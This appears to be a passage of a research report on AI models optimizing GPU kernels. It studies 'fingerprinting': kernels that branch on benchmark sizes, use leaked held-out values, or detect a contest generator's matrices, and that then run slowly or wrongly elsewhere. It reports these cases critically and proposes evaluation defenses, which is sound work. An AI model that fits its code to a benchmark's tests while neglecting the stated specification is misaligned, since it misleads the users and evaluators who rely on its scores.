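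### Fast code for the tested case

The d = 2 kernel comes from a task on sumcheck, a protocol for proving that a very long sum is correct. The task is to multiply matching entries from d tables and add up the products, all modulo a prime. In every visible configuration, d is 2 and the prime is 2⁶⁴ − 2³² + 1, known as Goldilocks. The held-out configuration has d = 3 and a smaller prime, 2³¹ − 2²⁷ + 1, known as BabyBear.

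In its fourth round, Opus wrote out the three multiplications needed for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case", and left a general loop for other values. This produced the speedups given earlier, 8.14 on the visible configurations and 0.90 on the held-out one.

The held-out test changed both d and the prime, so we can't tell from these two numbers which change removed the speedup. A second run of the same search suggests that the prime mattered. Its final kernel had no branch on d, yet its speedups were similar, 5.3 and 0.89. Opus had rewritten the multiplication for Goldilocks but kept the original for BabyBear. When Gallego varied the conditions separately, with tables of 2¹⁸ entries, this kernel was 3.7 to 11 times as fast as the original with Goldilocks and 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast with BabyBear.

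The task did not require this trade-off. GPT-5.5's kernel beat Opus's first kernel on both the visible configurations (10.1x speedup) and the held-out one (4.28x).

GPT-5.5 also wrote the fingerprint with the largest slowdown, in a task on three-dimensional Fourier transforms. Its kernel has separate routines for lines of 32, 64 and 128 points, the three visible sizes, and runs 2.95 times as fast as the starting kernel on them. For any other length, it computes the transform directly from its definition. At the held-out length of 256, this takes 256 multiplications for each output, whereas the algorithm it replaced needs eight short stages. The new kernel ran at 0.23 times the starting speed at that length.

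### Wrong results in code the search never ran

The task logup_gkr is part of a proof that every entry in a column comes from a given table. Gemini's kernel for this task had a 36.5x speedup with the Goldilocks prime but produced wrong results with BabyBear, the held-out prime.

The mistake is in Barrett reduction, a shortcut for computing remainders that replaces division by the prime with multiplication by a precomputed constant. For BabyBear, Gemini used a constant of about nine billion that was off by 5. GPT-5.5 used the right constant in the same task, and its speedups were 46.0 and 27.2.

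This looks like an ordinary bug. The visible tests never ran the BabyBear branch, so the wrong constant could not have raised the score, and Gemini received no error message to help it fix the constant. Sarkar lists other mistakes that pass at one shape and fail elsewhere, such as sums that are off by one element. A single correctness test with BabyBear would probably have exposed the wrong constant during the search.

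The second wrong kernel comes from hmc, a task that draws random samples in d dimensions. The visible values of d are 8, 16 and 32, and the held-out value is 24. Opus compiled a separate version for each visible value. At d = 8, the speed rose from 121 to 970 billion operations per second in one round, partly because the previous version had done the work for 32 dimensions at every size. The new code chooses a version like this:

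```
if d == 8:      run_8()
elif d == 16:   run_16()
else:           run_32()        # d = 24 also ends up here
```

With d = 24, the kernel processes 32 entries where the data has only 24. It raises no error, but the covariance of its samples is wrong by about ten standard deviations, according to Gallego. A check for d = 32 with a general fallback, similar to the guard for KernelBench's problem 92, would have prevented this. Gemini's kernel kept a general path and ran 17.6 times as fast as the starting kernel at d = 24. GPT-5.5's kernel had both a general path and a version for d = 24, and ran 18.6 times as fast.

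### The same size with different data

Another cryptographic task sorts points on an elliptic curve into buckets and adds up the points in each. Random numbers determine each point's bucket. All buckets are equally likely in the visible configurations, but the held-out one draws the numbers from a skewed distribution that puts about 38% of the points in a single bucket.

Gemini's kernel assigns each bucket to one thread, which adds its points one after another. This works well when every thread has about the same number of points. With the skewed data, one thread adds more than a third of the points while most of the others wait, and the speedup fell from 6.87 to 1.02. Opus instead used a list with room for 1,024 matches and a slow path for when the list is full. Its speedup fell from 8.36 to 1.18, which is just enough to count as a transfer.

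The held-out configuration and one of the visible ones both have 16,384 points, so a test on held-out shapes would have missed the problem. Zhang and colleagues' value tests would also have missed it, because they check only correctness. The same weakness could affect mixture-of-experts layers, where the load on each expert also depends on the data.

The other two kernels in this class, both written by Opus, gain speed on small sizes but lose it on larger ones. One simulates the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets. It ran at 0.96 times the starting kernel's speed on the two larger visible grids, but the search kept it because its gain on the smallest grid outweighed this loss in the average. On the held-out grid, which is also large, it ran at 0.94 times the starting kernel's speed.

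### A slowdown without any branch

Opus's kernel for multiplying numbers in a binary field, where addition has no carries, doesn't treat any configuration specially. The visible configurations use 128-bit numbers, and the held-out one uses 256-bit numbers made of two 128-bit halves. Apple's GPUs have no instruction for this kind of multiplication, so the kernel has to build it from simpler operations.

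Both cases rely on one routine that multiplies 64-bit pieces. Opus rewrote it to use a 16-value table private to each thread. The compiler copies the routine wherever the kernel needs it, three times per thread for the 128-bit numbers and 15 times for the 256-bit ones. With 15 copies, the thread needs more registers than it has, so the compiler moves some values to slower memory, which is called register spilling. Opus's kernel was 2.10 times as fast as the original on the visible configurations but 0.34 times as fast on the held-out one. Gemini's routine needed fewer registers, and its kernel's speedup rose from 3.44 on the visible configurations to 4.13 on the held-out one.

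Gallego counts Opus's kernel as a fingerprint because the compiler makes its speed depend on the configuration. That is a loose use of the term, since nothing in the code detects the benchmark. Opus never mentioned the 256-bit case in ten rounds of reasoning, which suggests it overlooked that case. Overfitting seems a better description, and a second AI auditor classified the kernel that way.

### Wins with no room to transfer

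The wave3d task simulates sound waves on a three-dimensional grid. Opus's kernel had a speedup of 1.26 on the visible grids, and the gain came from the smallest one, with 64 points per side. On the held-out grid, with 128 points per side, both the starting kernel and Opus's kernel reached 97% of the roofline.

A kernel at the roofline would have been only 1 ÷ 0.97 ≈ 1.03 times as fast as the starting kernel, so no kernel could have reached the 1.05 required for a transfer. An evaluator can avoid such false failures by measuring the starting kernel at the held-out configuration before the search begins and choosing another configuration if the kernel is already too close to the roofline.

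The calculation depends on an accurate roofline. Gallego's roofline assumes that all data comes from main memory, but the data for a small problem can stay in the chip's cache. For this reason, one of Opus's kernels, for a fluid simulation on a 256 × 256 grid, ran at 122% of its calculated limit. A time step of wave3d at 128 points per side moves about 25 megabytes, slightly more than the cache's capacity of about 24 megabytes, so the limit is probably close to correct there.

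The other case is Gemini's kernel for the number-theoretic transform, a Fourier transform on integers, which was 1.40 times as fast as the original on the visible sizes. The held-out size was so large that memory bandwidth limited every kernel, and all three models' kernels were only about 1.01 times as fast as the original.

### How reliable the counts are

Some of the small slowdowns in the scientific tasks may be measurement noise. In a heat diffusion task, neither Opus nor GPT-5.5 found a kernel that beat the starting one, so both runs ended with the starting kernel. Comparing that kernel with itself should have given a held-out speedup of 1.00, but the measured speedups were 0.86 and 0.82.

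Four of the seven failures in the scientific tasks involve differences no larger than this. GPT-5.5's and Opus's Ising kernels ran at 0.88 and 0.94 times the starting speed, and their fluid kernels at 1.01 and 0.97. The noise may be smaller in these tasks than in heat diffusion, and GPT-5.5's two kernels do contain branches for the tested sizes, but a single timing is weak evidence that those branches hurt performance. The cryptographic measurements are steadier. On three of the four tasks that Gallego measured repeatedly, the score varied by less than 1%, and on the fourth by about 10%.

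The failures are weaker evidence about shapes in particular, because in most of the cryptographic tasks the held-out configuration changes the prime, the data or another part of the computation, sometimes together with the size. Only eight of the 16 failures followed a change in problem size alone. Of those eight, the Fourier transform and the sampler with d = 24 are clear cases, two ran into the hardware's limit, and the remaining four are the Ising and fluid kernels.

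Identifying the causes also depends partly on judgment. The two auditors reviewed 21 kernels, including the 16 failures. The second auditor did not know the first one's answers and agreed with 15 of them. If the second auditor's view were accepted in every dispute, there would be seven fingerprints instead of nine and four harmless cases instead of two.

All runs used one chip, Apple's M1 Pro, and most lasted only 10 to 15 rounds, though the fluid simulation had up to 25. Gallego ran each combination of task and model once. Even if the 53 wins were independent, a failure rate of 30% would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20% to 44%. Searches of this kind can also vary a lot when repeated. For example, in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), one agent's speedup was 1.56 in the first run and 1.22 in the second.

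Gallego repeated three of Opus's cryptographic runs. The sumcheck slowdown recurred with different code, and a kernel that had transferred well did so again. In the binary-field task, all ten new candidates were slower than the starting kernel, so there was no speedup to examine. GPT-5.5 produced six of the nine fingerprints, but one run per task is too few to conclude that it is more prone to fingerprinting than the other models.

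### When special-casing is legitimate

Most of the fingerprints differ from that of the ReLU kernel, which returned its input unchanged. Opus's sumcheck kernel, for example, does the full computation for every d, so it would be legitimate in a task that fixed d at 2.

Gallego's specifications, however, required general code, and the one for sumcheck also prohibited hard-coding configuration values as compile-time constants. Opus followed the wording of that rule, since its kernel reads d from memory and then checks whether it is 2. But the prompts defined the score as the average over the test sizes, so the models got no credit for speed at any other size.

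GPT-5.5's explanation for one of its branches was "since the benchmark sizes are already known". This shows that it was fitting the code to the benchmark, but an engineer tuning for a known workload might write the same sentence, so the explanation alone isn't enough to tell gaming from honest specialization.

How a kernel handles cases missing from the visible tests is more informative. The specification for the Poseidon2 hash function listed three possible widths, but the visible tests used only width 3. Opus wrote code for all three widths and tuned each equally, while GPT-5.5 tuned only width 3. On the held-out width of 4, Opus's kernel ran at 1.06 times the starting speed and GPT-5.5's ran at 0.92 times.

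Opus's result there barely counts as a transfer, down from 1.63 on the visible tests. A task on chains of hashes is a clearer example. Opus sent both announced lengths through the same optimized routine, and its speedup was 17.3 on the visible configurations and 17.5 on the held-out one. Code that lists cases can therefore perform well on all of them, provided the author puts the same work into each.

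### Is a slow fallback a fault?

On the declared-shape view, only the declared cases count. The speed of the general loop wouldn't matter in a task that fixed d at 2, and Gemini's wrong BabyBear branch wouldn't matter in a task limited to Goldilocks. Gallego's specifications cover both primes, so that branch is a fault on all three views.

People who want kernels to work on unseen shapes disagree about whether a slow loop is acceptable. *Kernel Contracts* rejects any kernel that passes on the benchmark's shapes but fails elsewhere in the declared class. If failing means wrong results, Opus's sumcheck kernel passes, but its sampler for d = 8, 16 and 32 does not. Lange and colleagues also count a loss of speed on new shapes as overfitting, so the sumcheck kernel falls short by their standard too.

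For someone with a real workload, the answer depends on how often each case occurs. Let p be the share of the starting kernel's running time that goes to cases like the visible ones. The sumcheck kernel saves time overall if

p ÷ 8.14 + (1 − p) ÷ 0.90 < 1

which holds when p is above 11%. The same calculation for the two kernels with the largest slowdowns gives much higher shares:

| Kernel | Speedup, visible | Speedup, held-out | Share of time needed to break even |
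|---|---|---|---|
| Sumcheck, Opus | 8.14 | 0.90 | 11% |
| Binary field, Opus | 2.10 | 0.34 | 79% |
| Fourier transform, GPT-5.5 | 2.95 | 0.23 | 84% |

Opus's kernel should suit a user who mostly runs sumcheck with d = 2 and Goldilocks. The Fourier kernel would be a bad choice for anyone who spends more than a sixth of the time on sizes like the held-out one.

A fallback that is slower than the original program is hard to justify when the task covers the inputs that reach it, because the model could have kept the original code for those inputs. Doing so in the Fourier kernel would have raised the held-out speedup from 0.23 to about 1.00, with little or no loss at the tested sizes. Gallego's tasks fix the kernels' names, so the choice between the original and optimized code has to happen inside the kernels, and the extra code might slow them somewhat if it needs many registers.

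A kernel built this way would still count as a failure in Gallego's statistics, because its speedup of 1.00 is below the threshold of 1.05. A benchmark meant to encourage safe fallbacks should report kernels that match the original's speed separately from kernels that are slower.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

A more direct test for gaming would run each search under two specifications, with the same visible tests and score. One would state that only the visible configurations count, and the other that speed matters equally across the whole input domain. A system that follows its instructions should write code specialized for the visible configurations under the first specification, and code with more even performance across the domain under the second. If it neglects the untested cases under both, it is optimizing the score and ignoring the specification.

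Each combination would need perhaps ten runs, on more than one chip, because a single run can produce a different fingerprint or no win. A conventional autotuner should start from the same kernels. Because it has no knowledge of the benchmark, the speed it loses on held-out configurations would show how much overfitting comes from selection alone.

The evaluator should also change one parameter at a time. For sumcheck, it should time all four combinations of d = 2 or 3 with Goldilocks or BabyBear, and report the starting kernel's time and the roofline for each. Adding a BabyBear case to the visible correctness tests, but not to the timed tests, would show whether errors like Gemini's disappear once the search runs the code that contains them.

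## Whether held-out shapes remain a valid test when kernels are optimized against them

A task can declare that M runs from 1 to 8192 without revealing which values the evaluator will test. The hidden values are a fair sample of the family only while the optimizer can't fit its kernel to them. Such fitting is possible if the task description reveals the values, if they are easy to guess, or if the optimizer receives enough scores to work out what the evaluator is measuring.

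### When the task description names the hidden test

Gallego accidentally revealed the held-out configuration in three of the 12 cryptographic task specifications. The specification for Keccak, a hash function, stated that the held-out test would use a variant called SHAKE128, and Gemini's kernel has a branch for that variant's parameters. The specification for Kyber, a scheme for exchanging encryption keys, gave the modulus as "3329 or 8380417". The visible tests used only 3329, but GPT-5.5 wrote separate code for each value. In the third task, on chains of hashes, Gemini and GPT-5.5 both wrote a branch for the held-out digest length of 32 bytes.

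To measure the effect, Gallego ran the three tasks again with all three models. Each model worked once from the original specification and once from a version without the held-out configuration. The tests were the same both times.

| Task | Model | Held-out speedup, configuration named | Branch for it? | Held-out speedup, name removed | Branch for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keccak | Opus 4.7 | 14.03 | No | 15.95 | No |
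| Keccak | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.30 | Yes | 11.01 | No |
| Keccak | GPT-5.5 | 10.49 | Yes | 10.53 | No |
| Kyber | Opus 4.7 | Wrong result | No | 2.29 | No |
| Kyber | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | No | 2.17 | No |
| Kyber | GPT-5.5 | 2.31 | Yes | 0.68 | No |
| Hash chains | Opus 4.7 | 17.43 | No | 16.82 | No |
| Hash chains | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.33 | Yes | 20.32 | No |
| Hash chains | GPT-5.5 | 20.90 | No | 20.79 | Yes |

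All four branches disappeared when Gallego removed the name. This had little effect on speed for Keccak and the hash chains, because the held-out test runs the same core routine as the visible tests. In Kyber, a different modulus changes the arithmetic, and GPT-5.5's speedup fell from 2.31 to 0.68.

Chance could explain that drop, since each combination was run only once. It could also explain the opposite change in the other two models, which failed on the same task when the specification named the modulus and passed when it did not, although neither had written a branch for it. Over all nine pairs, seven kernels passed with the name and eight without it. The experiment shows fairly clearly that models use a leaked configuration, but not how much the leak raises the average result.

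The Kyber case also raises a difficulty for anyone who wants to declare the input domain openly. "3329 or 8380417" is a valid declaration of a domain with two members, but if the visible tests use one of them, the declaration reveals the other. Hiding one therefore achieves nothing, and an evaluator might as well test both openly.

### Values that are easy to guess

Gallego calls a parameter enumerable if it has so few plausible values that a kernel can contain a branch for each. Moduli for this kind of transform are enumerable because published standards use only a handful, such as 3329, 8380417 and 12289. A model can know these values even if the task doesn't list them. In the last row of the table, GPT-5.5 wrote a branch for 32-byte digests after that length had been removed from the specification, probably because a well-known signature scheme uses it. The guess did no harm because GPT-5.5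 tuned the kernel equally well for the other lengths. If it had tuned only for the guessed length, the held-out test would have measured its knowledge of standards.

Problem sizes are harder to guess if they aren't the usual powers of two. GPT-5.5's branches for power-of-two grids in the fluid and Ising tasks did not help on the held-out grids, which had 192 and 1536 points per side. But both numbers are multiples of 64, so a kernel that handles only complete blocks of 64 would pass. Sizes such as 4095 and 4097 would catch it, but if a benchmark always tests one above and one below a power of two, those sizes also become easy to guess.

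Exploiting the distribution of the data with a branch is even harder, because the program would have to read the data to find out how skewed it is. But a kernel can still be badly suited to a new distribution without any branch, as Gallego's bucket-sorting task showed.

Gallego also derives a limit on what guessing can achieve. Suppose a kernel has special code for L individual values, the likeliest value has probability μ, the evaluator draws N configurations, and special code can move the score by at most σ. Then the measured average exceeds the true average over the whole family by no more than this, in expectation:

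expected inflation ≤ 2σL × √(μ ÷ N)

For a kernel with special code for 20 values of M, tested on 30 values drawn uniformly from 1 to 8192, the limit is about 0.08σ. If there were only two possible values, the formula would give no useful limit.

The result covers only code that singles out individual values. A kernel can also treat a whole range differently, such as every M up to 16. In a simulation with 25,600 equally likely values, a search that grouped values into ranges inflated its score about 47 times as much as one that singled out individual values. Legitimate dispatchers also branch on ranges, so an evaluator can't simply prohibit it. Testing every range is better protection.

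### How repeated feedback weakens a test

Even shapes that nobody could guess become less informative if the search keeps receiving scores on them. Each round gives the search a little information about which kernels happen to do well on that particular sample. Gallego uses standard statistical arguments to give an upper limit on how much this inflates the scores.

Let a kernel's true score be its average over the whole family, and its measured score the average over N configurations drawn at random. Let B be the width of the range of possible scores. If the score is a fraction of the roofline, B is 1. The argument has three steps:

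1. Consider a kernel written before the draw. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, the chance that its measured score exceeds its true score by more than r is at most exp(−2Nr² ÷ B²).
2. Now let the search receive k bits of feedback. After one yes-or-no answer it can go on to either of two kernels, after two answers to any of four, and so on. In total, it can reach at most 2^(k+1) kernels.
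3. Add up the chance of a misleading score over all of these kernels, set the total to a small number β, and solve for r.

The result is:

r = B × √( ((k + 1) × ln 2 + ln(1/β)) ÷ 2N )

With probability at least 1 − β, no kernel in the search has a measured score more than r above its true one. Gallego works out the following cases for a search of ten rounds and β = 0.05:

| Feedback in each round | Bits in total | Configurations | r |
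|---|---|---|---|
| Keep or reject | 10 | 3 | 1.33 × B |
| Keep or reject | 10 | about 530 | 0.10 × B |
| Three timings of 64 bits each | 1,920 | 3 | 14.9 × B |
| Three timings of 64 bits each | 1,920 | about 67,000 | 0.10 × B |

In the first row, r is larger than the whole range of scores, so the bound gives no guarantee after ten rounds on three configurations, even with the least possible feedback per round. A kernel could measure at 100% of the roofline on those configurations and have a true average near zero without violating the bound.

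The bound allows for the worst possible optimizer, so the scores in such a search are not necessarily inflated. But Gallego also constructs an optimizer that inflates its score at a similar rate. The smallest example uses 48 random configurations from 12 equally likely groups, which a kernel can recognize. With six comparisons, the optimizer learns which group in each of six pairs occurs more often in the test. The final kernel is fast on the more common group in each pair and slow on the other. Its true average is unchanged, but in simulations its measured score rises by 14 points on a 100-point scale.

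The bound depends on several assumptions that real benchmarks often violate:

- The evaluator draws the configurations independently, from the same distribution that defines the true score. A hand-picked list of three sizes, like Gallego's own, doesn't qualify.
- The score has a lower and an upper limit. A speedup has no upper limit, so the evaluator would have to cap it or use the fraction of the roofline.
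- The score is an ordinary average. Gallego's searches used a geometric mean.
- The optimizer learns nothing about the test configurations except through the feedback counted in k.

The numbers can therefore guide the design of a test, but they can't serve as error bars for Gallego's results. They are also a strong reason to draw new shapes after the search has ended. The evaluator then tests a single finished kernel, so only the first step applies, and about 150 configurations are enough for r = 0.10 × B, however long the search was.

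### What live leaderboards and contests hide

FlashInfer-Bench's leaderboard uses hidden workloads, but Xing and colleagues describe it without specifying how many there are or how often they change. The leaderboard reports the running time on each workload. If that includes the hidden ones, every submission gives its author detailed feedback on them.

The project's 2026 contest seems to have been more open. The organizers provided the workloads and ran the official evaluation, according to *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), a report by one of the teams. Another team told its AI agent to work out groups of shapes "from the actual contest workload file", according to the instructions printed in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* (2026). One operator, Gated DeltaNet, had 54 workloads for generating tokens and 100 for processing prompts (Shin, Jang and colleagues,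 *Technical Report*, 2026). For prompts, the winning entry chose among several algorithms based on the number of sequences and tokens. This is sensible tuning for a declared workload, but it doesn't show how the entries perform on other requests.

The official results were unpredictable even though the shapes were public. On a rented cloud machine, Shin and colleagues' token-generation kernel was 1.98 times as fast as FlashInfer's. In an extra official round it ran at 0.80 times FlashInfer's speed, mainly because FlashInfer's time had dropped from 29.3 to 6.55 microseconds. A speedup on held-out shapes can also shrink because the baseline runs faster, so the evaluator should time the baseline alongside the kernel in the final test and give contestants the same timing program beforehand.

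KernelBot is a contest platform run by GPU Mode, a community of GPU programmers. Its task file lists the input sizes and random seeds. The sample task in GPU Mode's *Creating a Python Leaderboard* tests correctness at sizes 128, 129 and 256 and measures speed at 1024, 4096, 16384 and 65536. Participants can also view the reference code and evaluation scripts, according to GPU Mode's *Available Discord Commands*. According to *KernelBot*, the paper on the platform, the organizers release all submissions after each contest, which lets outsiders examine the winning kernels.

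The amount of feedback can be very large. In GPU Mode's second contest on QR factorization in 2026, a contestant named sankalp made more than 1,500 submissions in 14 days with the help of OpenAI's Codex and placed 12th of 183. In *Auto-research with codex*, sankalp reports receiving timings for each shape as well as the overall score. Even if every submission had returned only a single bit, Gallego's formula would require about 52,000 random configurations for r = 0.10 × B, whereas the contest scored 12 fixed cases.

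#### New matrices at the same shapes

An audit of that contest suggests that hiding shapes alone isn't enough. The contest required kernels to split a matrix into two factors, called a QR factorization, to within a stated tolerance. In *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI*, Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues (2026) tested the five top-ranked kernels on 1,050 further cases from the contest's generator. They kept the seven matrix sizes from the scored cases and varied the type of matrix, its sensitivity to rounding errors and the random seed.

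All five kernels had passed the 12 scored cases but failed some of the new ones. The winner, which was 107 times as fast as NVIDIA's routine, failed 155, and the others failed 46, 327, 3 and 357. NVIDIA's routine passed every case. Four of the five kernels check whether their input looks like one of the generator's special matrices at a scored size, and run dedicated code if it does. One of these kernels inspects four matrices in a batch of 1024 × 1024 matrices. If those four look nearly rank-deficient in the way the generator's matrices are, the kernel factors only 768 of the 1,024 columns.

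Different kinds of matrices exposed errors that the contest's ranked runs had missed, even though those runs already used additional seeds, derived from the listed ones, to generate new random matrices of the same kinds. Fountoulakis and colleagues did not repeat the QR failures in fresh environments, and they used slightly newer software than the contest. These reservations are minor because NVIDIA's routine had no failures under the same conditions. In the four linear algebra contests they audited, 18 of the 20 top kernels failed on valid new inputs.

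### A specification with hidden sizes

Gallego draws six rules from the Metal experiments:

- Check the task description for anything that identifies the held-out configuration.
- Assume that a model can guess any value from a short public list.
- Don't count on wording that forbids hard-coded values.
- Search each kernel for branches on configuration values, but expect to miss some problems. A text search would not have found the register spilling in the binary-field kernel or Gemini's wrong constant.
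- Measure speed on the held-out configuration as well as correctness, because most of the fingerprints were correct there but slow.
- Report the cause of each failure along with the failure rate.

The third rule goes a little beyond the evidence. The experiments show that the prohibition wasn't sufficient, but not whether it had any effect, because Gallego didn't run the tasks without it.

For the running example, a specification that follows these rules might look like this:

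```
operation      C = A × B
N and K        4096
M              every whole number from 1 to 8192
dtype          A, B and C in BF16; running totals in FP32
layout         contiguous rows, 16-byte aligned
other inputs   raise an error

visible tests  M = 1, 16, 128, 512, 1000 and 4096
hidden tests   32 values of M, drawn after submissions close:
               8 each from 1-16, 17-128, 129-1024 and 1025-8192
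matrix values  new random numbers at several scales, positive and
               negative, and matrices with many zeros
correctness    within the stated tolerance at all 32 sizes
speed          at least 0.9 times the reference at all 32 sizes
reference      cuBLAS, timed in the same session
fallback       the kernel may call the reference
```

M can be any integer, so a kernel must also work when M is not a multiple of the tile height. The speed requirement is a minimum, and a kernel that is fast for a few sizes can meet it by calling cuBLAS for the rest. Setting the minimum at 0.9 leaves some room for timing noise and for the dispatcher.

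The agent receives the whole specification, including the ranges, the number of draws and both thresholds. It doesn't receive the 32 sizes or the matrices, which the evaluator generates after submissions close. The agent can rehearse the final test any number of times by drawing its own sizes in the same way. To show that nobody picked the sizes to favor a contestant, the organizers can take the seed from a public random number published after the deadline.

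This is fair because the kernel can fail only at a size that the task explicitly required it to handle. The agents in AMD's held-out experiment were given no explicit requirement to handle the held-out sizes. A kernel can also include code for individual sizes without penalty, as long as it works well at all the others.

### Noise, coverage and the cost to specialized kernels

An unlucky random draw of sizes can make a kernel look worse than it is. Thirty-two sizes are enough to detect a kernel that fails across a whole range, but by the first step of Gallego's argument, the average over them could still be off by more than 0.2 × B. Two kernels with similar averages on different draws therefore can't be ranked. The organizers should test all submissions on the same 32 sizes, then publish those sizes and never use them for grading again.

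Timing also adds noise, especially for short runs. On Gallego's M1 Pro, individual timings varied by less than 5% for configurations that took at least 5 milliseconds, but some shorter ones varied more. Every size in the running example takes less than 0.3 milliseconds at the roofline. If a good kernel had a 1% chance of a bad timing at each size, it would miss the speed requirement for at least one size in 28% of tests. The evaluator should time many launches together and repeat any measurement that falls below the threshold before rejecting a kernel.

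The extra computing time is small for a single multiplication. At the roofline, 100 runs of both programs at 32 sizes take less than two seconds. Compiling a separate kernel for every size would take about 20 seconds, at the 0.63 seconds per kernel measured for the elementwise chain. Computing time is more of a problem for whole networks, or on a leaderboard with thousands of submissions. On a leaderboard, the organizers could run the hidden test only on final entries.

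A more serious objection is that the hidden sizes may not be the ones people use. If the evaluator drew all 32 values uniformly from 1 to 8192, the chance that none was 128 or below would be 60%, although a server that generates text may spend most of its time on sizes that small. Drawing from separate ranges fixes this, and the visible tests always include M = 1. A company with its own records could instead draw the hidden sizes from requests that arrive after the deadline, so that the test matches real use at least until the traffic changes.

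Zhang and colleagues' objection, that testing other shapes penalizes legitimate tuning, applies less to a minimum speed than to an average over hidden sizes. Under the specification above, a kernel tuned only for M = 4096 keeps its full speed there, and the kernel's author only has to add a guard and a call to cuBLAS for other sizes. But a minimum does not reward kernels for being faster than cuBLAS at the hidden sizes. A task author who wants to reward that has to include those sizes in the score, and specialized kernels will then do worse relative to more general ones. If the application really uses only one shape, the task specification should state that shape and hide only the matrix values.

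## Combining timings from many shapes into one score

A kernel tested at 32 values of M has 32 speedups, but searches usually use a single number to choose which kernels to keep, and leaderboards usually use one to rank them. The rule that produces this number determines which shapes are worth optimizing, and it can make the same kernel look like a large improvement or a slowdown.

### One kernel under eight rules

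Suppose an evaluator times a new kernel at three shapes and finds it correct at all of them.

| Shape | Baseline (microseconds) | New kernel (microseconds) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Large | 1,000 | 1,250 | 0.8 |

In the formulas below, b is the baseline's time at a shape, t is the new kernel's time, s = b ÷ t is the speedup, and n is the number of shapes. The call counts c are 1,000 for the small shape, 10 for the medium one and 1 for the large one, based on how often an application calls the kernel on each. The weights w add up to 1.

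| Rule | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of speedups | sum of s ÷ n | 1.93 |
| Geometric mean of speedups | (product of all s)^(1/n) | 1.47 |
| Median speedup | middle value of s | 1.00 |
| Worst case | smallest s | 0.80 |
| fast_p with p = 1 | share of shapes that are correct with s > p | 33% |
| Ratio of total times, one call each | sum of b ÷ sum of t | 0.82 |
| Ratio of total times, real call counts | sum of c × b ÷ sum of c × t | 2.53 |
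| Weighted sum of speedups | sum of w × s | 3.48 |

Only the two ratios of total times measure how long the GPU is busy, and they disagree because they are based on different workloads. The large shape takes 90% of the baseline's time with one call per shape, while the small one takes 83% with the real counts. Adding up one run of each shape still weights the shapes unequally, and the weights depend on the sizes that the benchmark's designer happened to pick.

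The weighted sum in the last row uses each shape's share of the baseline's time as its weight (10/12, 1/12 and 1/12). These are the right weights in the wrong formula. The application finishes 2.53 times as fast, not 3.48 times. To get 2.53 from the same weights, one has to average the inverse speedups and invert the result:

overall speedup = 1 ÷ (sum of w ÷ s)

This is a weighted harmonic mean, and it equals the ratio of total times with real call counts.

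### What each rule encourages

An optimizer with limited time could next double the kernel's speed at the small shape, saving 1.25 microseconds per call, or at the large shape, saving 625. The arithmetic mean rises by 1.33 in the first case and by 0.27 in the second, so maximizing it favors the shape that already has the highest speedup. The geometric mean rises by 26% either way, so maximizing it favors whichever shape is easiest to improve by a given percentage. With one call per shape, the ratio of total times hardly changes in the first case and rises from 0.82 to 1.53 in the second.

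The median depends only on the middle of the list, so a kernel can be very slow on almost half of the shapes without lowering its score. Scoring by the worst case rewards improvements only on the weakest shape. By that rule, the new kernel ranks below an unchanged kernel, which scores 1.

fast_p rewards getting as many shapes as possible over a threshold. A shape at 1.01 counts as much as one at 4, and a shape at 0.99 counts as little as one that fails. The exact definition can matter too. Xing and colleagues count speedups greater than p, while Younesian and colleagues count those of at least p, which would raise the example's fast_1 from 33% to 67%.

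#### Arithmetic means in AgentKernelArena

AgentKernelArena averages the speedups over a task's shapes arithmetically and then gives the kernel points:

score = 20 if it compiles + 100 if it is correct + 100 × average speedup if it is correct

The kernel in the example would get 313 points. An unchanged kernel would get 220, although the unchanged kernel is faster whenever the three shapes occur equally often. Younesian and colleagues chose a term that grows linearly with the speedup because it distinguishes between fast kernels, whereas fast_p counts all kernels above its threshold equally.

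They also use an arithmetic mean across tasks, which a few large speedups can dominate. On the 148 Triton-to-Triton tasks, Cursor with GPT-5.3-Codex had an arithmetic mean speedup of 1.65 but a geometric mean of 1.04. Only two tasks (1.4%) reached a speedup of 2. Since three quarters of the speedups were 1.03 or less, those two must have averaged about 30 or more to raise the mean to 1.65.

The choice of mean also changes the ranking. These are the three best results for writing HIP kernels from PyTorch programs:

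| Agent | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Share of tasks with a speedup of at least 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor with Opus 4.6 | 6.89 | 4.49 | 75.0% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 6.70 | 4.53 | 79.2% |
| Cursor with Opus 4.7 | 6.65 | 4.64 | 83.3% |

The geometric mean reverses the order. Neither order is very reliable, because the first agent's arithmetic mean had a standard deviation of 1.15 between runs.

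#### Threshold curves in FlashInfer-Bench

FlashInfer-Bench computes fast_p over a kernel's workloads for many values of p, which gives a curve that starts at the share of correct results (p = 0) and falls as p rises. The curve keeps information that an average would lose. For example, Xing and colleagues report that for attention kernels and for matrix multiplications written in Triton, AI systems reached less than half the speed of the best existing kernels on more than half of the workloads.

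A single point on the curve can be misleading. Xing and colleagues list the leaderboard's top three models at p = 0.95 as Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, in that order. Ranking them by their share of correct results reverses the order, with GPT-5 at 83.9%, o3 at 71.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 48.8%. A user who needs a kernel that works everywhere would choose a different model from one who can fall back on a library.

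Xing and colleagues summarize the curve by the area under it. For a single shape with speedup s, the curve is 1 up to p = s and 0 after that, so its area is s. The area under the full curve is therefore the arithmetic mean of the speedups, with failures counted as zero. In the example, it is 1.93. If the curve stops at p = 2, the largest speedup is capped at 2, and the area is the mean of 2, 1 and 0.8, or 1.27. An area is hard to interpret without knowing the largest p it includes.

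The workloads come from real requests, but fast_p does not weight them by how often they occur. Thinning out similar cases removes most of the frequency information, so a rare long prompt can count as much as a batch size that occurs thousands of times.

### The argument over the geometric mean

In the 1980s, computer scientists debated how to combine results from a set of programs into one score for comparing whole computers. Fleming and Wallace (1986), in *How not to lie with statistics*, argued that taking the arithmetic mean of normalized results leads to mistaken conclusions and that the geometric mean avoids them.

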